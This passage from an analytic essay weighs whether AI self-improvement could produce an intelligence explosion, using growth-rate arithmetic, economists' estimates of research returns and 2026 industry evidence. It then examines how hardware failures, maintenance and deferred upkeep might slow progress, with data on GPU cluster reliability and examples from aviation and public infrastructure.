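Good's argument is that machines will improve, but it doesn't specify how quickly. The speed depends on what is usually written r, the number of times AI capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done on a subject so far, measured for example in researcher-years. Capability here means the amount of research AI can do in a given time.

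Suppose AI has reached its present level after 1,000 researcher-years. If r is 1, the total must rise to 2,000 for capability to double and to 4,000 for it to double again. The first doubling therefore takes 1,000 more researcher-years and the second takes 2,000. If r is 2, the total must grow by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41, for each doubling. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.

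If AI does all the research, each doubling of its capability also doubles the speed of research. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. The infinite series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.707), or about 3.4 years. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the doublings take 1, 2, 4, 8 years and so on.

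| Doublings | Capability | Years if r = 2 | Years if r = 1 | Years if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 times | 1.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 times | 2.8 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 3.3 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 3.4 | 20 | about 1 million |

Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and slower than exponential if r is below 1. If r is 0.5, a 60-year-old reader would probably live to see four doublings but might not live to see the fifth.

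Physical limits would stop any real machine from becoming infinitely capable after 3.4 years. But if r stayed above 1 for just ten doublings, AI would become a thousand times as capable.

Small errors in r matter a great deal. Ten doublings take about six years if r is 1.2 and about 25 years if it is 0.8.

In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an even faster explosion, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. He supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once the designers are machines whose own speed doubles each time, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole series takes four years. This assumes that the thousandth improvement takes no more work than the first, which is equivalent to making r infinite. Yudkowsky later abandoned the estimate.

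### Do improvements get harder to find?

Hanson had attacked that assumption in his 1998 comment on Vinge. People who imagine an engineer repeatedly redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, he wrote, assume that the task stays equally hard each time. He expected the engineer to make the easy improvements first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early, and further years of study eventually add less. Better design tools had also made chip engineers more productive for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because their task had become harder.

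The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adds that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns. A network that learns to recognise speech does not also discover a better way to train networks. This was true of the speech recognisers he had in mind, but AI systems now write much of the code that researchers use to train new ones. His distinction still matters, because writing code that someone else has specified is easier than finding a new learning method.

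The best measurements of research getting harder are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This figure, which critics of the intelligence explosion often cite, supports them less than it seems to. The number of researchers doubled roughly every ten years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two. Each doubling of researchers therefore yielded about five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5.

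Chip improvement didn't become explosive in the formula's sense because people did the research, and their number doesn't double whenever chips improve. Automating chip design alone would not have been enough either, since each generation also needed a more expensive factory. Bloom's figures for the American economy as a whole imply that r is only about a third, which is much less favourable to an explosion. The value evidently varies a great deal between fields, and Good's argument depends on the value for AI itself.

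Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate r for AI software, with the number of chips held constant. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that the computing a language model needs halves every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They shorten this to six months to account for improvements made after the initial training. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put r above 1.

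Ho and Whitfill reply in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that such estimates use flawed data and models. For example, a count of researchers leaves out the computers they use to test their ideas. If companies gave each researcher far more computing power during the same years, some of the progress came from that increase, and the true r is lower than estimated.

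The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth and that Chalmers's defence of them fails. He argues that ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can delay an entire process, and that enormous increases in computing often bring only modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for instance, needed exponentially more computing to keep raising their ratings by the same number of points.

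Whether those chess gains were modest depends on the scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, and a player rated 800 above about a hundred times as many. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers concedes that his argument will fail on some scales of intelligence even if it succeeds on others, and Walsh makes a similar point about logarithmic scales. Defining capability by how quickly AI completes a given piece of research avoids most of this difficulty, because time has a natural unit.

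### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argue that the difficulty of understanding intelligence will delay the Singularity. They say Kurzweil's timetable requires a massive acceleration in brain science. But as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, a problem Allen and Greaves call the "complexity brake". They add that major discoveries come irregularly, so nobody can expect them to follow a smooth curve.

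Kurzweil replied in *MIT Technology Review* that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks, because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome contains about 50 million bytes of information after compression, and that roughly half of that concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come from a much smaller set of patterns, repeated many times and then adjusted by experience.

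This answer shows that the instructions are short, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has worked out perfect play. In addition, the genome builds a brain only inside living cells, over years in which the child is constantly learning.

Allen and Greaves wrote that people couldn't create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. AI companies have since built today's systems mainly by training large networks, without that understanding. This weakens the complexity brake argument in a way that neither side emphasised, because the brake on brain science hasn't prevented rapid progress in AI. A similar brake could still slow AI research if each better training method takes more specialised work to find, but that would appear as a low value of r.

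### Experiments that thought cannot hurry

In *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly imagines that a machine more intelligent than any human appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He predicts that "not much" happens the next day. Some enthusiasts expected such a machine to work out how proteins fold within hours, order custom-made proteins by email and have working nanotechnology within days. Kelly thinks they confuse intelligence with work. No one can discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Researchers have to experiment on living things, which takes months or years.

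One reader replied that scientists increasingly experiment on detailed computer models. Protein folding partly supports both sides. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins very accurately, in far less time than a laboratory needs. But the program had been trained on about 170,000 structures that biologists had spent decades measuring.

Kelly's objection is strong against the forecast that new medicines will arrive days after superintelligence. It is weaker against machines that improve AI, because experiments on software don't have to wait for cells to grow, though they do need computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model. A million automated researchers sharing the same computers would have many more ideas than they could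 test.

Eth and Davidson accept that months-long training runs and limited computing power for experiments would slow progress. They reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for experiments and training, so the delays could shrink as the software improves. Companies can use a gain in efficiency to train the same model faster or a better one in the same time, and so far they have done some of both.

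Progress could still be very fast even with a delay that nobody could shorten. In the example with r = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months. If every doubling required a three-month training run, the acceleration would stop there, but capability would still double four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase.

In 1998, More argued that a superintelligence would face a different kind of delay, because it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became apparent, because they first had to reorganise their work. A hospital or a building firm may take just as long to reorganise around AI. But an AI company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, although it still depends on other firms for chips and electricity.

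### How much AI research AI does in 2026

Most evidence about AI improving AI comes from companies that sell it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The company had already reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The increase shows how heavily they use Claude, but a program's usefulness doesn't grow in proportion to its length.

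Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more relevant to Good's argument. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. These are again the company's own results.

People's estimates of how much faster they work with AI differ widely. Anthropic's staff put the gain at about fourfold with Mythos Preview, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

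Anthropic also says it has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This is compatible with a fourfold gain on some tasks. If researchers spend half of an eight-month project on work that Claude makes four times as fast, and the other half waiting for experiments that it can't speed up, the project still takes five months, which is only 1.6 times as fast.

OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Such an intern can speed up a researcher's work considerably, but it doesn't yet complete Good's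 loop, in which the machine also decides what to try next.

Cunningham and colleagues cite some outside evidence about that harder part. In a 2025 study, experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly relative to human ones. A 2026 account of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in both the systems' judgement and their execution.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can contribute to its own improvement without causing an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and multiply three quantities.

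1. The return to research is how fast software efficiency grows compared with research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year by the group's estimates, so the return is about 1.
2. The return to efficiency is how much the index rises as software becomes more efficient. The group puts this at 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. The return to capability is how much each additional point on the index raises research effort.

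The loop keeps accelerating on its own if the product is greater than 1. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI had made researchers four times as productive over that range, the gain would be about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

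At 9%, the product is about 0.56. With staff and computers held constant, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 1.35 times as long as the last. Without help from AI, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. So AI is making a real difference to its own development, but on these figures progress would still gradually slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

The group calls this a very rough calculation, and other reasonable inputs change the answer. It uses the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff, which the group thinks is very likely too high. It also combines what staff said about Mythos Preview with the test score of a different model. With METR's highest figure, a twofold gain, the result falls to about 4% per point. But if software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one estimate, rather than threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and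 Anthropic's 9% would be enough. The group also thinks the return to capability is rising, so it doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not continue for long. Suppose two necessary parts of training each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The total computing needed falls by only about half, because the other part hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also learns to improve the part holding it back. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first at narrow tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. This is the modern form of Chalmers's worry that one ability might improve without improving others.

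Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. The group cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If many new methods work well only at large scale, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of methods they could use. Perhaps, though, researchers found large-scale methods because companies kept buying more chips, and would have found others if computing had been scarce.

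More money could keep the process going even where software improvements alone could not. Better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which train better AI. The group's fuller model includes this loop, which is slower than software improvement because it requires building factories, data centres and power stations.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the speed of AI progress from the strength of the feedback. Productive researchers can make AI advance quickly even if the feedback is too weak to amplify itself. Strong feedback can also begin before anyone notices an acceleration. In the paper's model, the industry as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single company is, if companies learn from one another's improvements.

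The rapid progress of recent years can't show whether the loop sustains itself, because nobody has yet seen how fast AI improves when staff and chips stay constant. By the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, the leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, and the world's stock of AI chips has more than tripled annually.

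## How complex systems degrade

Every chip that AI companies add can fail, and somebody then has to repair or replace it. The engineering objection to a Singularity starts from this fact and has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Complex systems degrade unless people maintain them.
2. The upkeep they need grows as they become larger and more numerous.
3. People often put off upkeep.
4. Machines will not take over the upkeep soon.
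5. Therefore upkeep and breakdowns will slow progress so much that people now alive will miss the Singularity.

The first premise has a modest version and a bold one. The modest version is that complex systems need upkeep. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it leaves a Singularity possible, because people or machines might do that upkeep. The bold version is that systems become harder to keep running as they become more complex, until repair can't keep up with failure. If that were true, progress would stop at some level of complexity however hard people worked. Critics of the Singularity have mostly argued for something close to the bold version.

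### The worry in the Singularity debate

In 1998, Gregory Benford put the objection very briefly, as a "resistive term". In physics, this is the part of an equation that represents a force opposing motion, such as air resistance. Benford expected breakdowns to interrupt any small group that tried to leave the rest of humanity behind. The group would also still have physical needs, and would have to defend itself against people who envied it. He didn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, so it could slow the group a great deal or hardly at all.

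Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, called software brittle because it "breaks before it bends". One wrong character may stop a program from running, whereas a bridge with one loose bolt still carries traffic. He also thought that software was getting worse as hardware got better. Around 1990, a program on his laptop took about an hour to index his files for searching. Ten years later, on a much faster laptop, the indexing had to run overnight. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, and doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work.

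Lanier argued that as programs grow, they contain more and more old code that doesn't quite fit with the new, and that programmers in a hurry make this worse. He expected that if hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, almost everyone alive would be occupied with maintaining computers, on "a planet of helpdesks". That period is now mostly over, and most people don't maintain computers for a living. Lanier left open whether bad software results from human failings or large programs are bound to be unwieldy.

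Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that complex software need not be brittle. The programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care rarely break down. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to underestimate what their field will achieve. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could sequence the rest in fifteen years. He blamed slow programs on users who kept demanding new features, and argued that faster computers would soon have removed the delays if users had been content with the old ones.

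Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. In his own companies, three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. That is roughly a twelvefold gain, which implies doubling every seven years, close to his estimate. But when programmers produce software twelve times as fast, the amount of software that needs maintenance also grows twelve times as fast.

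Thomas Ray, a biologist known for his self-copying computer programs, thought engineers were already close to the limit of what they could manage. Alan reprints the exchange from Kurzweil's 2005 book. Ray wrote of "alarming failure rates" in satellites, space probes, the Pentium chip and operating systems. The largest programs then had tens of millions of lines of code, and he doubted that people could manage hundreds of millions or billions. Kurzweil asked which failure rates Ray meant, and replied that human error caused most of the alarming failures, that the Pentium's faults had caused almost no repercussions, and that every complex process is imperfect, including human thought.

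Kurzweil judged the Pentium too favorably. Intel estimated that the chip's best-known fault affected only about one in nine billion divisions, but replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. Kurzweil's more general point was better. Thomas Ray had listed failures without counting successes, which can't show that the failure rate is rising.

Vernor Vinge took the worry more seriously than Kurzweil did. In a talk to computer professionals, Vinge (2005) described a future called "Legacy Software Forever", in which computing levels off, perhaps because people can't manage complexity above a certain limit. He offered a half-joking "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law": the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then raise that maximum by only the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in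 chips would bring only linear progress in what computers can do.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, imagined how the Singularity might fail to arrive. Software projects fail more and more spectacularly. Human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point. Customers who can't make use of better hardware stop buying it, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law fails before it reaches a physical limit. In 2040, nerds in old people's homes are still asking where the Singularity is. Vinge called the early years of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

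One symptom on his list is falling demand for advanced hardware, but AI companies are buying more chips every year.

### Can people manage billions of lines of code?

Google was evidently managing code on the scale that Ray thought unlikely. In January 2015 it kept about two billion lines of code in one shared store, according to a 2016 article by its engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg. About 25,000 programmers used the store. On a typical working day, people made 16,000 changes and automated tools made another 24,000.

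The comparison slightly overstates Google's achievement, because Ray was thinking of single systems, while Google's two billion lines make up many separate programs, and one can often fail without stopping the others. A closer match is the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which grew from about 10,000 lines in 1991 to more than 40 million in 2025. In 2000, Lanier was dismayed that people placed such hopes in Linux, which he regarded as primitive 1970s technology under a new name. Since 2017, all 500 supercomputers on the standard list of the world's fastest have run Linux.

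Even in Linux, the 40 million lines don't all depend on one another. Much of the code operates particular devices, and any one computer needs only a small part of it. Engineers divide large systems into parts that interact in a few well-defined ways, so that a programmer can change one part without understanding the rest. People haven't needed to manage a billion lines without such divisions, though nobody has shown that they could.

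Kurzweil had also replied that machine intelligence wouldn't require billions of lines of code. He was right about today's language models. Their abilities come mainly from billions of numbers that the training process sets, and the code that runs them can be short, though the machinery that trains them is very complicated.

### Five kinds of degradation

**Physical wear.** Parts deteriorate with use. Flash memory, for example, stores electrons behind a thin insulating layer. Each erasure damages the layer a little, so a typical cell lasts for a few thousand erasures. Replacing old equipment doesn't prevent all failures, because some new parts are defective. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of training language models on newly introduced AI chips, describes frequent disruptions from the start.

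The software engineer David Parnas argued in *Software Aging* (1994) that programs age when their owners fail to update them as needs change, and when people who don't understand the original design make changes that damage it. Many older programs store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and can't store a number above 2,147,483,647. They will reach that limit on 19 January 2038, and some will then give the year as 1901, even though their code hasn't changed.

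Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of an IBM operating system, turned similar observations into general laws. A program that people use in the real world must keep changing or become steadily less satisfactory. Each change makes it more complicated unless somebody works to simplify it. These laws don't cover programs that solve a fixed problem, such as finding square roots. Lehman also expected growth to slow as complexity built up, but Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found in 2000 that Linux had been growing faster and faster.

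The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of **technical debt** in 1992, comparing rushed code to borrowed money. Suppose programmers at an online shop save ten days by copying the code for calculating sales tax into twelve places instead of organising it properly. Every later change to the tax rules takes an extra day, because somebody has to find and alter all twelve copies. After ten changes they have lost all the time they saved, and they lose another day with each further change until they rewrite the code.

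**Accidents in tightly linked systems.** In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will occasionally have serious accidents however careful their operators are, because the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and failures spread too quickly for people to intervene. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station.

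Google's cloud services failed in this way on 12 June 2025. Engineers had added faulty code two weeks earlier, but it did no harm until somebody entered a rule with blank fields. Google's systems copied the rule around the world within seconds, and the program that checks customers' requests crashed everywhere. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. But when the program restarted in one of the largest regions, so many copies started at once that they overloaded a database they all needed.

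Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied medical accidents, observed in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain faults. They keep running because they have spare capacity and people work around the problems. A hospital can treat patients safely with one lift out of order, two nurses off sick and a monitor that gives false alarms. Serious harm usually requires several faults to coincide, so a system can work well even though its faults can never all be removed.

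### Why larger machines stop more often

The effect of size on reliability is unusually easy to measure in AI training. Companies train large language models on thousands of connected GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. The GPUs work in step on the same model, so when one fails, the others usually have to stop too.

If any of N parts can stop a job, and each part runs for an average time M before failing, the average time between stops is M/N. A thousand parts that each last ten years on average will together fail 100 times a year, or once every 3.65 days. The rule assumes that the parts fail independently and that failure is equally likely at any time.

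*MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between AI chips, gives an example. If each link between a GPU and the network lasts five years on average, a system with 100,000 such links has one fail about every 26 minutes.

In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) tested the rule on 11 months of data from two Meta clusters. The rule fitted jobs from about 32 to 4,000 GPUs well. They projected that a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours and one on 131,072 GPUs about every 14 minutes.

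Their data also show that age explains only some of the failures. One cluster's failure rate varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A software bug caused many failures in late 2023, and network links on a few faulty servers caused many more in summer 2024. Sometimes the rate only appeared to rise, because engineers had added a check that revealed existing faults. In one cascade of the kind that interested Perrow, a job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, displacing lower-priority jobs 548 times.

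Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs went better than the projection. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. Yet the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and people had to intervene significantly only three times because ordinary automation handled the other interruptions.

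### How checkpoints and spare machines limit the loss

The main protection is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's current state. After a failure, engineers or automated tools replace the faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint. Without checkpoints, Meta would have had to start over after every failure, and a 54-day run with a failure every three hours would practically never have finished.

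Saving checkpoints too often wastes time, and saving them too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Kokolis and colleagues use a standard approximation for the best interval between saves, √(2wT), where w is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and T is the average time between failures. Suppose T is three hours and restarting takes five minutes.

- If saving takes five minutes, the best interval is √(2 × 5 × 180), or about 42 minutes. By their formula, the cluster then spends about 76% of its time on useful training.
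- If saving takes 30 seconds, the best interval falls to about 13 minutes and the useful share rises to about 90%.

Better software can therefore recover most of the lost time without making any part more reliable.

Spare machines shorten the restart. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a model trained on 60 servers, with four more kept in reserve so that a broken server could be replaced immediately and repaired later. Some failures don't require a replacement. *Leto* (2026) cites a report on 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures.

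Methods for handling failures during AI training have improved quickly. Meta spent 56% of the training time of its OPT-175B model dealing with failures, according to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). ByteDance later kept 9,600 GPUs at 97% useful time for three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95–97% useful time for a regular Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. That job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3.

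| Training job | GPUs | Average time between failures | Useful training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, Meta, 2021–22 | about 1,000 | not given | 44% |
| Llama 3, Meta, 2024 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | not comparable | 97% |
| Regular Meta job, 2026 | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta estimate, everything restarts, 2026 | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
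| Meta estimate, one group restarts, 2026 | 98,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

The last two rows come closest to the bold version of the first premise. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting everything takes up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight for training between failures. Re-establishing the connections alone takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs.

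If restarts always took ten minutes, the useful work done by N thousand GPUs would be proportional to N(1 − N/180), which peaks at 90,000 GPUs. Adding more GPUs would reduce the total, because the failures they caused would waste more computing time than they contributed.

In response, the engineers divided the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, the other 11 groups pause briefly and continue. After repairs, the failed group copies the current state of the model from the others and rejoins. In each 18-minute cycle, the whole cluster trains for eight minutes, stops for three, and runs with 11 groups for seven. The useful share of the cluster's time is therefore (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18, or 80%. Under the same assumptions, adding chips becomes counterproductive at about 250,000 chips instead of 90,000.

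The 80% is calculated from one short test, in which the engineers deliberately stopped one group. The pauses they measured add up to nearly five minutes, which would reduce the useful share to about 72%. A software bug caused 45 seconds of the delay, and a system for smoothing the cluster's power use caused another 45. The team says it has since found remedies for both. The smoothing system illustrates another of Perrow's arguments, that safety equipment can cause new problems.

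The 18-minute figure may also be too pessimistic. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and even with the old method it would spend 80% of its time training. This estimate assumes that each server in the larger cluster fails no more often than one in the smaller cluster.

### Faults that nobody notices

Failures that stop a job are easy to detect. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) distinguishes them from implicit failures, which give no clear signal. A job may hang without an error message, or its results may slowly go wrong. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces a wrong answer and reports no error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while training its Gemini models.

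Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or impossible numbers to seven servers, and some of the investigations took several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, had jumped by more than ten million. A model that learns from data may be less brittle than the software Lanier described, but faulty hardware can still damage it.

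Training clusters, like Cook's hospitals, often run with faults, including slow machines. *Mycroft* (2025) describes chips that delay training without stopping it, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that a single slow GPU can slow down thousands of others. *MCCL* cites evidence that partial failures caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average.

So far, the total computing lost to failures hasn't seriously slowed AI. The computing used for the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, so a company that loses 10% of its computing to failures reaches any given level less than a month later than it otherwise would. Losing 56%, as Meta did with OPT-175B, delays it by about six and a half months. Either is a one-time delay, provided the lost share doesn't keep rising.

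### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the best theoretical reply to the bold version. In lectures in 1952, he worked out how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. The simplest method uses three copies of a part and accepts the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 1%, that is about 0.03%, so tripling the equipment reduces the error rate by a factor of about 34.

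The device that compares the answers can also fail. Von Neumann showed that repeated voting could still control errors, as long as each three-way voting device failed less than one time in six. Above that rate, errors build up no matter how many times the vote is repeated.

Adding parts can therefore make a system more or less reliable. The M/N rule applies when every part has to work, but extra parts help in a system with good spares. Engineers can often choose which kind to build, and dividing a cluster into groups makes it somewhat more like a system with good spares.

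Spares help much less when one cause can disable all of them. If a tenth of the errors in the earlier example affect all three copies at once, the chance of a wrong majority rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%, so three copies are only eight times as reliable as one. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical navigation computers running the same program. They failed less than a tenth of a second apart because neither could handle a number larger than its programmers had expected, and the rocket broke up. In his 2005 talk, Vinge worried about a much larger shared weakness, the dependence of nearly everything on semiconductor chips. He doubted that software would fail everywhere at once as long as people used several different kinds.

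### Why flying became safer

Airliners are the strongest practical evidence against the idea that complexity must make systems less reliable. A modern airliner contains far more software and electronics than one from 1970. Yet Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the risk of dying in an airline accident had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. That is about a 39-fold drop, with the risk roughly halving every decade.

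Kurzweil was therefore right to use aircraft as an example, although software has caused fatal accidents. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after a control program acted on false readings from a single sensor. Boeing's revised program compares two sensors. Even with both crashes included, 2018–22 was the safest period in Barnett and Reig Torra's data.

Aviation achieves this through upkeep, so its record also supports the modest version of the first premise. Airlines replace parts before they are likely to fail. Once every several years, mechanics take much of each aircraft apart to inspect it, which can require tens of thousands of hours of work. Investigators study each serious accident, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of the same type. If this work stopped, the aircraft would gradually become dangerous.

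Airlines have also had decades to learn about designs that change slowly. The first Boeing 737 flew in 1967, and airlines are still buying new versions. Self-improving machines would have to redesign themselves much more often, leaving less time to discover each design's faults. AI clusters are a closer comparison, because their owners replace the chips every few years. Between OPT-175B and Meta's 32,000-GPU job, the number of chips grew about thirtyfold, but the share of time lost to failures fell from more than half to about a twentieth.

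## Why maintenance is put off, and what follows

The third premise of the engineering objection is that people often put off upkeep. Public records show fairly well how often they do and what it costs them. Regulators can ground an airliner if its mechanics skip an inspection, but few owners of buildings, bridges or old computers face such a direct penalty for neglect.

### When postponed work counts as deferral

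FASAB, the board that sets the American government's accounting rules, counts overdue repairs as deferred maintenance in its *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 42* (2012). It excludes work that expands an asset or upgrades it for a different use, such as adding a third lane to a two-lane bridge.

Each agency's managers decide what condition is acceptable, so two agencies with identical leaking roofs can report different backlogs if only one considers the leak unacceptable.

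Letting something wear out can also be sensible, and the National Academies list "run-to-failure" among the normal maintenance strategies. For example, an office manager can wait until a light bulb burns out to replace it, and a warehouse due for demolition next spring doesn't need a new roof. FASAB tells agencies to count work on unused property only if the property needs it to stay in acceptable condition, perhaps to comply with the law or to keep its value until a sale.

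Official maintenance backlogs include some jobs that nobody should do. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example in *Federal Real Property* (2023). Brookhaven National Laboratory's backlog estimate included a retired steam plant that managers had deliberately stopped maintaining, as well as equipment that the laboratory already planned to replace.

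Putting off maintenance on something due to be replaced becomes neglect if the replacement never comes. At a federal records warehouse in Maryland, workers covered the leaking roof with a temporary membrane in 2012, which was reasonable if a new roof was coming. But by 2023 managers had been seeking repair money for more than fifteen years, the membrane had worn out, and the whole roof needed replacing. Leaks had also caused mould, which cost about $1.3 million to remove.

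### Why owners put it off

Voters rarely notice successful maintenance, because nothing goes wrong. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested a similar idea in 2009 by comparing votes in American presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster, but not for money spent preparing for one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians also get little credit for maintenance such as repainting a bridge, although it isn't quite the same as building flood defences.

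Assets also outlast the terms of the officials who fund them. Water pipes last about 30 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deferred Maintenance and Repair at Civilian Agencies* (2024). At least seven presidential elections take place in that time, so an official who skips maintenance will probably have left office before the pipes burst.

Accounting rules make postponing maintenance look free. If the government borrows $1 million, the debt appears on its balance sheet, but if it postpones $1 million of roof repairs, it records neither a cost nor a liability. The Treasury Department's *Required Supplementary Information* (2026) lists the total for postponed repairs separately, and auditors check such supplements less thoroughly than the main accounts.

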